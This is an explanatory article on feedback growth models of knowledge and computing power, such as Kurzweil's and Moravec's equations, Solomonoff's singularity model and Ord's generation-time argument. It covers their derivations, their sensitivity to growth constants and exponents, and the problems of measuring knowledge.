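# Feedback growth models of knowledge and computation, the evidence for them and their sensitivity to constants

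## The models and the claims they make

A feedback growth model of knowledge and computation is a small set of equations in which knowledge and computing power raise each other. Engineers who know more about building computers build better ones, and better computers help them learn more. Forecasters use such models to argue that computing power, and artificial intelligence with it, will grow exponentially or faster. The idea predates the equations. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and in 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for such an event.

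The best-known version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He sketched it in a 2001 essay and set it out more carefully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

### Kurzweil's two equations

The model has two quantities that change over time, knowledge (W) and computing power (V). W is the amount of know-how the world has at a given moment for designing and building computing devices, and dW/dt is its rate of change. Kurzweil treats W as cumulative because engineers add new techniques to the ones they already have. V is the number of calculations per second that a unit of money buys, so a machine that is twice as fast and twice as expensive leaves V unchanged.

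Two equations connect W and V:

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Both links are proportional, which means that doubling one side doubles the other. The fixed multipliers c1 and c2 are the proportionality constants. Their product, k = c1c2, is the growth constant, and everything the model predicts about speed depends on it. The derivation takes a few lines (exp(x) means e raised to the power x, with e about 2.718):

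- Put c1W in place of V in the equation for dW/dt. This gives dW/dt = c1c2W = kW.
- Divide both sides by W, which gives (1/W)(dW/dt) = k. Knowledge grows by the same fraction of itself per year at every date.
- The left side is also the rate of change of ln W, the natural logarithm of W. So ln W rises along a straight line: ln W = ln W0 + kt, where W0 is the stock at time zero.
- Take the exponential of both sides: W = W0 exp(kt) = W0 exp(c1c2t).
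- Multiply by c1 to get computing power: V = c1W0 exp(kt).

This is exponential growth, so the doubling time is the same whatever the starting level. Setting W equal to 2W0 gives a doubling time of ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.69/k. Knowledge and computing power both double every two years with a growth constant of 0.35 per year, and every year with a constant of 0.69 per year.

W, the stock of knowledge, has no natural unit. Halving the unit doubles the measured value of W, halves c1, doubles c2, and leaves k unchanged. A forecaster can therefore estimate k from a growth curve, but c1 and c2 have no separate values until someone chooses a measure of knowledge.

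*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) gives an earlier version of the model, which sets W equal to c2 times all the computing power accumulated since time zero. This version has a small flaw. Taken literally, W starts at zero and stays there, because the model needs knowledge to produce computing power and computing power to produce new knowledge. The 2005 version fixes this by adding a starting stock, W0, but it still leaves out what people learn without computers. Knowledge doesn't grow in the model when V = 0, although people worked out how to build the first computers without having one.

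### Kurzweil's reasons for the links

Kurzweil argues that computing power leads to more knowledge because engineers use powerful computers as tools to design still more powerful ones, and to do it more quickly. In essays reissued for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) contrasts the first computers, which engineers designed on paper and assembled by hand, with later ones, which they designed on workstations that work out many of the details automatically. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) repeats the argument that each advance makes the next stage easier to design.

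That is a good reason to expect dW/dt to rise with V, but a much weaker reason to expect it to rise in proportion to V. If a chip designer spends one hour in ten waiting for simulations, a computer twice as fast saves half an hour and leaves the other nine hours unchanged. Kurzweil calls his treatment a "first-order analysis" and a "simple model", which seems right. He also calls the two equations "observations", but the appendix contains no measurements of knowledge on which to base them.

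He says his linear equation relating computing power (V) to knowledge (W), V = c1W, is conservative, because innovations usually improve V by a multiple. This argument supports a steeper relation than the one he uses. His examples are CMOS (a low-power way of building circuits), more efficient wiring on the chip, pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished) and the fast Fourier transform (an algorithm that greatly reduces the work of a common calculation). Each raises V by its own factor, and the factors multiply. Suppose the world starts with one unit of knowledge and adds ten more, each an innovation that doubles performance. Computing power rises 1,024-fold if the doublings are independent, compared with 11-fold under V = c1W.

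So the linear link is conservative if innovations are independent and equally useful, but it would be optimistic if later innovations helped less than earlier ones. Kurzweil does not discuss that second case in the appendix.

### Growing resources and the double exponential

A constant k gives a constant doubling time, but in Kurzweil's data the doubling time got shorter. By his account, computing power per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the turn of the century. He argues that this happened because people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, which pays for more research.

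He therefore adds a third quantity, N, the resources deployed for computation, and lets it grow exponentially at its own rate c4 from a starting level c3:

N = c3 exp(c4t)

New knowledge now comes from the total amount of computation, which is spending times computing power per unit of spending:

dW/dt = c2NV

The solution follows the same path as before:

- Substitute for V and N: dW/dt = c1c2c3 exp(c4t) W.
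- Divide by W. The growth rate of knowledge is now c1c2c3 exp(c4t), which itself grows exponentially.
- Add up that growth rate from time zero to time t: ln W − ln W0 = (c1c2c3/c4)(exp(c4t) − 1).
- Take the exponential: W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(exp(c4t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. At t = 0 the bracket is zero, so W equals W0. When c4 is very small, exp(c4t) − 1 is close to c4t, so the formula reduces to W0 exp(c1c2c3t), which is plain exponential growth with a fixed level of resources.

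Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge starts with a doubling time of two years and resources grow at 5% a year. Resources then double about every 14 years, and the doubling time of knowledge halves over the same interval, to one year after 14 years and six months after 28.

Kurzweil's printed solution leaves out the "− 1". This is harmless for most purposes, because any constant multiple of a solution to this equation is also a solution, and the growth rate is still right at every date. But the printed W0 is no longer the stock at time zero. If W0 is set to today's knowledge, the printed formula starts too high by a factor of exp(c1c2c3/c4), which is 1,024 in the example above. The model itself reaches that level only after 14 years.

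The treatment of N has drawn a more serious objection. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review from 2010, asks why resources grow by the clock instead of growing with knowledge. It's a fair question, since Kurzweil's own story is that better computing attracts the spending. If N were proportional to W, the right-hand side would contain W squared, and the solution would reach infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. (Kurzweil's "Singularity" is something else. He uses the word as a metaphor for change too fast for present-day people to follow, and says that rates of change never become infinite.)

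Sandberg's further claim that any positive feedback from W to N would have this result is slightly too strong. If N grows only with the logarithm of knowledge, then in suitably scaled units dW/dt = W(1 + ln W). In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec also solves this equation, and gets W = exp(exp(t) − 1) for a stock that starts at one. This double exponential grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date.

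Kurzweil reaches the same equation in the appendix through a different argument. He argues that the value of a network with n users grows as n log n, since each user gains from a larger network, but less than proportionally, and he adds a matching term W ln W to the growth of knowledge. His printed solution, exp(exp(t)), again lacks the "− 1". Here that is an error, because the function solves dW/dt = W ln W rather than the equation printed above it, though the growth is still double exponential. The network argument is weaker than the algebra because it concerns what a network is worth to its users, and Kurzweil doesn't explain how that bears on the rate of discovery.

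### Moravec's alternative

In a short note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. With the units scaled to remove the constants, this is V = exp(W), where V is computing power and W is knowledge. He then tried three assumptions about who produces the knowledge.

| Who adds to knowledge | Rate of change | Knowledge | Computing power |
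| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, at a steady pace | dW/dt = 1 | W = t | V = exp(t) |
| Computers only | dW/dt = V | W = ln(−1/t) | V = −1/t |
| People and computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | W = ln[1/(exp(−t) − 1)] | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1) |

In the two cases with computers, time runs up from negative values and both quantities become infinite at t = 0.

The case with people alone may be the most important one for testing these models. A constant number of engineers adds to knowledge at a constant pace, and because the effects of innovations multiply, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). This case involves no feedback, yet Kurzweil's two equations give the same curve for V from a different cause. A century of exponential growth in computing power is therefore not, by itself, evidence that computers speed up the growth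 of knowledge.

Moravec thought the case in which both people and computers contribute was the most realistic. Growth looks like Moore's law for a long time, because V is tiny beside the human contribution of 1, and turns upward very late. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people do, the infinite date is still about three and a half of the old doubling times away, or roughly seven years if the doubling time was two years. When they contribute as much as people, it is about one doubling time away, or two years.

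He justified V = exp(W) with the same reason Kurzweil gave for calling the linear link conservative, and with similar examples: a sorting method that halves the computation, a processor design that gets twice the work from the same number of gates, and a circuit advance that fits twice the gates into a given space. But he also called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so the factors don't all multiply. Searching through a growing body of knowledge may also take more and more computation. He tried weaker forms, such as the exponential of the square root of W, and found that the singularity remained. It disappeared only when he weakened the link to V = W, which is Kurzweil's equation.

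Kurzweil considers equations of this explosive type in the appendix but rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine given finite matter and energy, and because he says the trends to date match a double exponential. The first argument is weaker than it looks because, as Sandberg points out, a model with a singularity can describe the present and the near future well, then stop applying before the date when it predicts infinity, as factors it leaves out take over. The choice between the two types of model therefore depends on which fits the data better.

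The disagreement between the two men is also partly about what to count as a unit of knowledge. Suppose we measure knowledge by its effect on computers, as U = exp(W). Moravec's link then becomes V = U, which is exactly proportional. The feedback is still strong: with computers doing all the research, dU/dt = U², so the link from computing power to knowledge is now the one that isn't proportional. A claim that either link is proportional has no content until someone specifies how to measure knowledge without using computing power.

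### Three claims to test

Kurzweil's forecast rests on three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that each link is proportional. In economic terms, each link has an elasticity of one, meaning that a 1% rise in knowledge brings a 1% rise in computing power, and a 1% rise in computing power brings a 1% rise in the rate at which knowledge grows. Growth could still be exponential if neither link were proportional. For example, if computing power rose with the square of knowledge, and the rate of knowledge growth rose with the square root of computing power, the two departures would cancel exactly, so each link has to be tested separately. If the departures don't cancel, growth follows the more general equation dW/dt = kW^φ, with φ different from one. An exponent below one gives growth slower than exponential, and an exponent even slightly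 above one gives a finite-time singularity.

The assumption that the constants stay constant was already in doubt when Kurzweil wrote the appendix, since shrinking doubling times had forced him to add N. Adding N mostly shifts the problem, because the forecast now needs resources to keep growing at the rate c4. By Kurzweil's own later figures, the doubling time did not keep shrinking as it was supposed to. In 2005 he put the doubling time of computing power per unit cost at one year. His 2024 book puts it at about sixteen months, and says that a dollar then bought some 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, which agrees with the sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000, and a double exponential would have given more. These figures are rounded, and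 the 2005 one may have been a generous reading of a few good years.

The remaining claim is that growth doesn't saturate. Neither of Kurzweil's versions contains a ceiling where growth would flatten out, as it does on the S-shaped logistic curve. He argues that each paradigm (his word for a method such as shrinking transistors on a flat chip) follows an S-curve, and that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so computation as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He calls the resources behind this process "relatively unbounded", because each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He accepts that matter and energy impose limits, but expected them to matter only within a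 couple of centuries.

Some other feedback models include limits on growth. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), for instance, has knowledge generating new knowledge but adds a term that slows growth when materials, people, money, energy or computing power are scarce. Kurzweil's equations, V = c1W and dW/dt = c2V, have no such term. They also don't include paradigms, so they can't be used to predict when the next one will be ready. The orderly succession of S-curves is a generalisation from four past transitions between paradigms, which the forecaster has to add to the model.

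## What changes in a constant or an exponent do to the forecast

Kurzweil's forecast holds only if the growth constant k stays fixed and the exponent φ equals one. To see how much depends on each, suppose knowledge starts at W0 = 1 and doubles every two years, so that k = 0.3466 per year. Knowledge then grows 1,024-fold in 20 years and 32,768-fold in 30. If V = c1W, computing power grows by the same factors.

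### Errors in the growth constant

If the true k is 20% higher than the forecaster thinks, the 15 doublings become 18, and knowledge in year 30 is 262,144. If k is 20% lower, there are only 12 doublings, and knowledge is 4,096. The two results differ by a factor of 64. The date of a 1,024-fold gain changes much less, from year 20 to about year 17 with the higher k or year 25 with the lower.

Because ln(W/W0) = kt, the elasticity of W(t) to k is kt. With k at about 0.35 per year, a 1% error in k changes the forecast level by about 3.5% in year 10 and by more than 10% in year 30. Knowledge takes (ln M)/k years to multiply by a factor M, so a 1% error in k changes that time by about 1%, however large M is. An error in W0 matters even less. Overstating the starting stock by 20% overstates every later level by 20% and makes every forecast date about six months too early.

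Forecasts of dates are therefore safer than forecasts of levels, and Kurzweil mostly forecasts dates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he fits a double exponential to past computers and finds that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of what a functional simulation of the human brain needs, around 2023. He estimates that a simulation including the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would need 10^19, which his curve reaches around 2031. A thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain therefore shifts the date by less than nine years, as long as the curve is right.

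*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift. The error of a forecast τ years ahead is τ times the error in the estimated growth rate, plus the sum of the random shocks along the way. The expected squared error grows roughly as τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated rate, and it is the larger term when the forecast reaches further ahead than its data reach back (τ > m).

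In their data, transistor prices fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 per year over 38 years, with a standard deviation of 0.24 in the yearly changes. That implies a standard error of about 0.04 in the rate, or 8% of it. For memory chips the same calculation gives 14%. An error of 20% in k is therefore large but not extraordinary. When the error in the rate is combined with the yearly variation, a 30-year forecast of transistor prices has a standard error of a factor of about six in either direction, assuming the underlying trend never changes.

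### A constant that declines

The trend may well change. If useful ideas get harder to find, c1 or c2 will fall over time, and k with them. The simplest version lets k shrink at a steady rate δ:

dW/dt = k exp(−δt)W

- Divide by W. The growth rate of knowledge is k exp(−δt), which starts at k and fades towards zero.
- Add up the growth rate from time zero to time t: ln W − ln W0 = (k/δ)(1 − exp(−δt)).
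- Take the exponential: W = W0 exp[(k/δ)(1 − exp(−δt))].

This is a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped. As t grows, exp(−δt) approaches zero and W approaches a ceiling of W0 exp(k/δ). With δ = 0.05, k/δ is 6.93 and the ceiling is 1,024. Knowledge would pass that level in year 20 if k stayed fixed, but never reaches it when k declines.

The formula is also Kurzweil's double exponential with the sign of one constant reversed: c4 pushes the growth rate up, and δ pulls it down. The example comes out as follows when the growth rate changes by 5% a year in each direction:

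| Growth rate of knowledge | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 5% a year | 15 | 80 | 218 |
| Stays at k | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Rises 5% a year | 90 | 149,000 | 30 billion |

A forecaster would struggle to tell the first two rows apart early on. In year 5 the Gompertz curve has reached 4.6 and the exponential 5.7, and a slightly lower k would explain the gap just as well. The Gompertz curve also doesn't look as if it is flattening, because yearly additions to knowledge keep growing until about year 39, when W is 377, or 37% of the ceiling (a logistic curve steepens until 50%). Only a plot of the growth rate, or of ln W, shows the slowdown from the start.

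The ceiling is extremely sensitive to δ. Halving δ from 0.05 to 0.025 squares the ceiling, to about a million, and with δ = 0.01 it is about 10^15. That is too high to matter in a 30-year forecast, but the decline still reduces knowledge in year 30 from 32,768 to about 8,000. Estimates of the ceiling from early data are therefore very unreliable, even when there is good evidence of some decline.

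W can grow without limit even when the growth rate declines. If the rate falls as k/(1 + δt), the solution is W = W0(1 + δt)^(k/δ). With δ = 0.05, W reaches 573 in year 30 and keeps growing. W has a ceiling only if the growth rate, summed over all future time, is finite.

### The exponent

In the general equation, dW/dt = kW^φ, the exponent φ says how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. For any φ other than one, the solution takes three steps:

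- Divide both sides by W^φ: W^(−φ)(dW/dt) = k.
- The left side is the rate of change of W^(1−φ)/(1 − φ). So W^(1−φ) rises or falls along a straight line: W^(1−φ) = W0^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)kt.
- With W0 = 1, take the root: W = [1 + (1 − φ)kt]^(1/(1−φ)).

When φ is below one, the bracket grows steadily and W follows a power of time. When φ is above one, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((φ − 1)k), when W becomes infinite. With W0 = 1, every case starts with the same growth rate, so the rows below differ only in the exponent.

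| φ | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | 1,024-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 38 | year 179 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 194 | 1,250 | year 28.9 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | year 20 |
| 1.1 | 70 | 135,000 | infinite at year 28.9 | year 14.4 |

Exponential growth requires φ to be exactly one, because the growth rate of knowledge, kW^(φ−1), is otherwise not constant as W grows. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. With φ = 0.9, every tenfold increase in knowledge cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, and with φ = 1.1 it raises the rate by about a quarter. The effect of even a small departure from one therefore builds up as knowledge grows.

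Some economists have used the knife-edge at φ = 1 to argue for exponential growth. Sandberg describes work by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who require that a plausible history of knowledge never reach infinity at a finite future time or zero at a finite past time. Exponents above one lead to infinite knowledge in finite time, and exponents below one imply zero knowledge at some past date (28.9 years before the start for φ = 0.9 in the example), so only φ = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg rightly replies that there is no reason to demand that so abstract a model hold for all time. An error about the distant past is no reason to reject φ = 0.9 as a description of the next thirty years.

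Over such a period, small departures from φ = 1 also matter less than the term "knife-edge" suggests. An exponent of 0.99 gives 19,800 in year 30, and 1.01 gives 58,600. A 20% error in k produces a much wider spread, although the 0.99 curve eventually falls behind every exponential and the 1.01 curve becomes infinite in year 289. For φ near one, the change in ln W is about (φ − 1)(kt)²/2, so the effect of an error in φ grows with the square of the horizon, while the effect of an error in k grows in proportion to it. In year 30, an error of 0.04 in φ changes the forecast about as much as a 20% error in k. By year 60, an error of 0.02 in φ is enough to match it.

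The date of a singularity is more sensitive to φ. The time left is 1/(φ − 1) divided by the current growth rate, or about 14 current doubling times for φ = 1.1. If the estimate is 1.1 with an uncertainty of 0.05 either way, the singularity could fall anywhere between year 19 and year 58. If the uncertainty is 0.1, it might never happen.

An exponent below one and a declining constant can also produce the same growth curve. Setting δ = (1 − φ)k in the slower decline above, k/(1 + δt), makes the two solutions identical. The curve that reached 573 is also the curve for φ = 0.856. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a record of W over time whether knowledge has become harder to extend because there is more of it, or because something else has worsened with the years. The distinction matters if someone proposes doubling the research budget, because faster discovery would bring the slowdown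 sooner in the first case but not in the second.

The forecast can also depend on which of two exponents is larger. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a growing stock of ideas that produces new ones, but subtracts a cost of generating and checking them, which also rises with the stock. If the cost has the higher exponent, knowledge settles at a finite level. If the exponents are equal, the result is another knife-edge. If idea production has the higher exponent and that exponent is above one, knowledge can become infinite in finite time. Suppose that in the running example, with φ = 1, the cost starts at 1% of the gain. If the cost grows with the square of knowledge, the ceiling is 100. If it grows as W^1.5, the ceiling is 10,000, and if it grows as W^1.1, the ceiling is 10^20. The starting cost is the same in all three cases, so measuring it today gives almost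 no information about where growth stops.

### Just short of a singularity

In a 2003 note, Moravec tried to find out where the singularity comes from. He writes exponents above one as (n + 1)/n and solves dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) with x(0) = 1. The solution, x = (n/(n − t))^n, becomes infinite at t = n. His unit of time is 1/k, or 2.9 years in the running example, so φ = 1.1 means n = 10 and gives the 28.9 years in the table. As n grows, the exponent approaches one and the singularity comes later, but it occurs for every finite n. The formula becomes the ordinary exponential only in the limit as n goes to infinity.

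He then looked for growth between the two using logarithms, which rise more slowly than any power. Multiplying the right-hand side of dx/dt = x by 1 + ln x gives the double exponential already described, which stays finite. Squaring that factor gives exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1, and raising it to any power (n + 1)/n above one gives a singularity at t = n. Multiplying by a second factor, 1 + ln(1 + ln x), without raising the first factor to a higher power, gave a triple exponential, which also stays finite. A third factor gave a quadruple exponential. In each case, raising the last factor to a power above one produced a singularity again.

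*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the general rule behind these cases. Suppose growth follows dW/dt = f(W), where f is always positive. A small gain dW takes time dW/f(W), so the time needed to grow from W0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(W) between those limits. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. For f = W^φ, it is finite whenever φ is above one. For f = W ln W, it is infinite, because it grows as ln(ln W), which rises very slowly but has no upper limit.

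Ord also questions whether the knife-edge is as unlikely as it is usually thought to be. The view that an exponent of exactly one is unlikely assumes a power law in which φ could have been any number, but a W ln W term might arise quite naturally instead. His example resembles Kurzweil's network argument, but replaces network users with AI researchers who learn a little from one another. He concedes that the zone is narrow, and that duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

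Whether a singularity exists may be the wrong thing for a forecaster to worry about, because the integral test depends on what happens as W goes to infinity, while a forecast covers only the next few orders of magnitude. In the running example, dW/dt = kW(1 + ln W) never becomes infinite, but it produces a billionfold gain in about 9 years. The model with φ = 1.1 does have a singularity, yet it takes 25 years to produce the same gain. By year 30, W in the model without a singularity has more than 14,000 digits. That model grows faster at first because 1 + ln W is bigger than W^0.1 until W reaches about 5 × 10^15, and any real limit may well come before that.

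### Resources that depend on knowledge

Exponents above one appear whenever knowledge also increases the resources that go into research. In a 1999 note, Moravec supposes that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W, so total computing power is W². Adding a steady human contribution gives dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

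This is essentially Sandberg's objection that Kurzweil's N depends only on time when it should depend on W. In the running example, resources (N) start out growing at 5% a year, and Kurzweil's model keeps that rate fixed. If resources instead grow because knowledge (W) does, and knowledge starts out growing at about 35% a year, then N is proportional to W^0.144 and φ becomes 1.144.

| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
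| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources grow 5% a year regardless | 7.2 | 90 | 2,300 | 149,000 |
| Resources grow with knowledge | 7.3 | 122 | 14,900 | infinite |

After five years the two versions differ by less than 3%, which no real measurement of knowledge could detect, but fifteen years later one of them is infinite. Spending data would settle which version is right by showing whether computing budgets rise faster when computing improves faster. If budgets follow general economic growth instead, Kurzweil's treatment is fine.

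Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already put such a loop into equations. In his model, c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, measured relative to the human community. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, and the constant R is the rate of spending on machines that do research. If R is one, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

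dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that a purely human community doubles x every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733. To solve the pair:

- Divide the first equation by the second. This gives c dc = (R/A)dx.
- Add up both sides from the starting point, where c and x are both one: (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1).
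- Put the resulting x back into the first equation: dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² means that c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Integrating from c = 1 to infinity gives that date:

| Spending R | Date of the singularity | Solomonoff's printed figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 years | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 years | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 years | 21.51 |

The printed figures, which Sandberg's survey repeats, are all about a tenth of a year too high, but this doesn't affect the conclusions. The date of the singularity depends only weakly on spending. Cutting the budget by 99% delays it by 17 years. At a hundredth of the spending, researchers at the start mostly wait for the ordinary fall in prices to make the machines affordable. Prices fall tenfold in about 13 years, so each further tenfold cut in the budget adds roughly 13 years. The speed of progress has a bigger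 effect. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of four, the singularity for R = 0.1 comes after 6.9 years rather than 11.0.

The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which computing improves. If progress instead gets harder as x rises, so that the rate is Ac/x^β, the same steps give dc/dt growing as c^(2/(1+β)) when c is large. The exponent is 2 when β is 0 and falls to 1 when β reaches 1, where the singularity disappears. Solomonoff's result therefore holds under moderate diminishing returns but not under strong ones, and the essay contains no evidence on which of these chip research has faced.

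His dates were also rough, as he acknowledged. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and that 10,000 such machines would match the community. At his rate of progress, all 10,000 would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025. If ten million dollars were spent each year from then on, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later. In an afterword he said that the brain figure might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and the number of machines needed too high by at least as much. Either error alone would move the starting date by about 6 to 13 years. The two errors work in opposite directions and so would tend to offset each other, but that is not much of a reason to trust the forecast.

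### Loops that take time

All these equations assume that an improvement starts helping at once. In practice, somebody has to design a chip, build it and put it to work before it can speed up the design of the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so knowledge can't become infinite by any date, whatever the exponent.

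Suppose each generation in the running example takes a fixed two years and adds W^φ to knowledge. With φ = 1, knowledge doubles every two years, as before. With φ = 1.1, knowledge became infinite by year 28.9 in the continuous equation, but with two-year steps it reaches only about 10.6 million in year 30. That is still more than 300 times the figure for φ = 1. Growth therefore still accelerates when generations have a fixed length, but knowledge no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

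The singularity returns only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Ord illustrates this with an idea from Solomonoff. If machines do the research and each generation doubles their speed, a first generation of two years is followed by one of a year, then six months, and the whole series ends after four years. Generation times can shrink more slowly than this and still produce a singularity, for example if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the sum of the generation times has no limit and there is no singularity. The gain per generation matters little by comparison, and can even get smaller each time, provided the gains still add up without limit.

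Ord concludes that loops of this kind normally grow faster than exponentially but without a singularity, so such growth is no longer a curiosity between two regimes. The argument against a singularity is convincing, because building factories and training models take time, and some of that time will be hard to shorten. The argument is weaker for forecasts over a decade or two. If the time per generation can fall from two years to two weeks before reaching a minimum, the continuous equation may be a good approximation for most of that decline.

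### Where the equations stop

Nobody in this literature seems to expect infinite knowledge. Solomonoff writes that infinities in science usually signal a "breakdown of the validity of the equations", and he expected to need only a hundredfold growth of the research community. His model with R = 0.1 reaches that level about six weeks before the date at which growth becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, regard singularities as idealisations that point to an abrupt change of regime. Sandberg also defends such models, and Ord adds that a model may fit for only a short time and still be right over a very wide range of capability.

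With φ = 1.1, knowledge reaches a million in year 21.6 and a billion in year 25.2. A forecaster who thinks growth will hit a limit between those levels, but doesn't know where, can still place the date within that 3.6-year period, though not predict what happens afterward.

All this assumes that the model holds until the limit is close, and attempts to fit such models to world population give reason for caution. Johansen and Sornette found that population had grown faster than exponentially for most of the past two thousand years, and that a singularity would occur if the growth rate rose as any positive power of population, however small. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, but the date was not well determined. Their simplest fit to population gave 2078, fits with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 also captured the acceleration, and a direct fit had many solutions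 of nearly equal quality. A fit published in 1960 had given 2026.

The growth rate of world population peaked around 1970, some eighty years before the singularity that Johansen and Sornette predicted. They count the peak as the beginning of the change of regime, and eighty years is only about 4% of the record they studied. But the 1960 model, which described the previous two millennia well, gave useful forecasts for only about ten years after it was published.

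## Choosing measures and designing a test of the feedback

The population models described the past well but predicted what came next incorrectly. Kurzweil's equations have a more basic problem, because nobody can check whether V = c1W without a way to measure W.

A record of computing power alone is enough to estimate the growth constant k, but not c1 and c2 separately. With k = 0.35, for example, c1 = 1 and c2 = 0.35 fit the record exactly as well as c1 = 100 and c2 = 0.0035, and more data on V would never distinguish the two pairs.

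A change of unit alters c1 and c2 but keeps the link proportional. A change of scale can alter the shape of the link as well. Take Moravec's case in which a constant number of people do all the research, so that V = exp(W) and dW/dt = 1:

- Define a new measure of knowledge, U = exp(W). The first link becomes V = U, which is proportional.
- By the chain rule, dU/dt = exp(W) times dW/dt, which is U.
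- Since U equals V at every date, this is the same as dU/dt = V.

The result, V = U and dU/dt = V, is Kurzweil's model with both constants equal to one. But no computer does any research here. The second equation is true because U and V rise together, not because V produces U. So an exponential trend in V, which isn't evidence of feedback on its own, still isn't evidence when some measure of knowledge rises in proportion to V.

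The same change of measure can make any link in which V rises with W linear. If V = f(W), researchers can measure knowledge as f(W), so they have to choose the measure of W without looking at V.

### What the available measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | Papers, books and conference reports | Importance, secret work, know-how that nobody writes down |
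| Patents | Requests for legal protection of inventions | Trade secrets, changes in law and filing habits |
| First-rate findings | Discoveries that experts judge important | Small improvements that add up |
| Benchmark scores | Tasks that a system can do | The know-how behind the score, anything above the test's ceiling |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Computation saved in reaching a fixed capability | Hardware know-how, differences between tasks |

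Publications have the longest record. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fitted growth curves to the cumulative output of four databases up to 2018 and found growth of 4.10% a year since the seventeenth century (doubling every 17.3 years) and 5.08% a year since 1952 (doubling every 14.0 years). Cumulative counts suit W because W is a stock, but they can only rise and they smooth out bad years, so a close exponential fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

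Bornmann and colleagues concede that more papers may not mean more usable knowledge, since scientists can split their results into smaller pieces. They also cite Fanelli and Larivière, who found that the number of papers per scientist, adjusted for co-authorship, had not increased in a century. The rise in papers may therefore mostly reflect a rise in the number of scientists, which is an input to research rather than an output. Paper counts also miss secret work. Publication in the physical and technical sciences slumped around the Second World War, when British engineers secretly built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers.

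Growth rates differ even between patent counts. Applicants filed a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, up 6% in a year, according to *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. But WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) reports that international applications, which seek protection in several countries through a single filing, rose by only 0.7% that year and by an average of 0.1% a year over 2020–2025.

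Part of the 6% may not reflect innovation. According to ABC Color's *Las solicitudes de patente globales baten récords, estimuladas por la IA* (2026), patent offices in countries such as Britain and Australia reported many applications from people who had no lawyer and had apparently used AI drafting tools. WIPO warned that this could reflect new ways of using the patent system rather than more investment in innovation. If so, cheap computation would raise the patent count without adding to knowledge, and in a test of feedback the result would look the same as real feedback.

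Weighting findings by importance changes the shape of the growth curve as well as its level. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the cumulative number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of total research investment, while second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings arrive at a steady pace and the total number of findings grows exponentially. If computing power also grows exponentially over the same period, counting only first-rate findings gives Moravec's exponential link between knowledge and computing power, while counting all findings may give Kurzweil's linear one.

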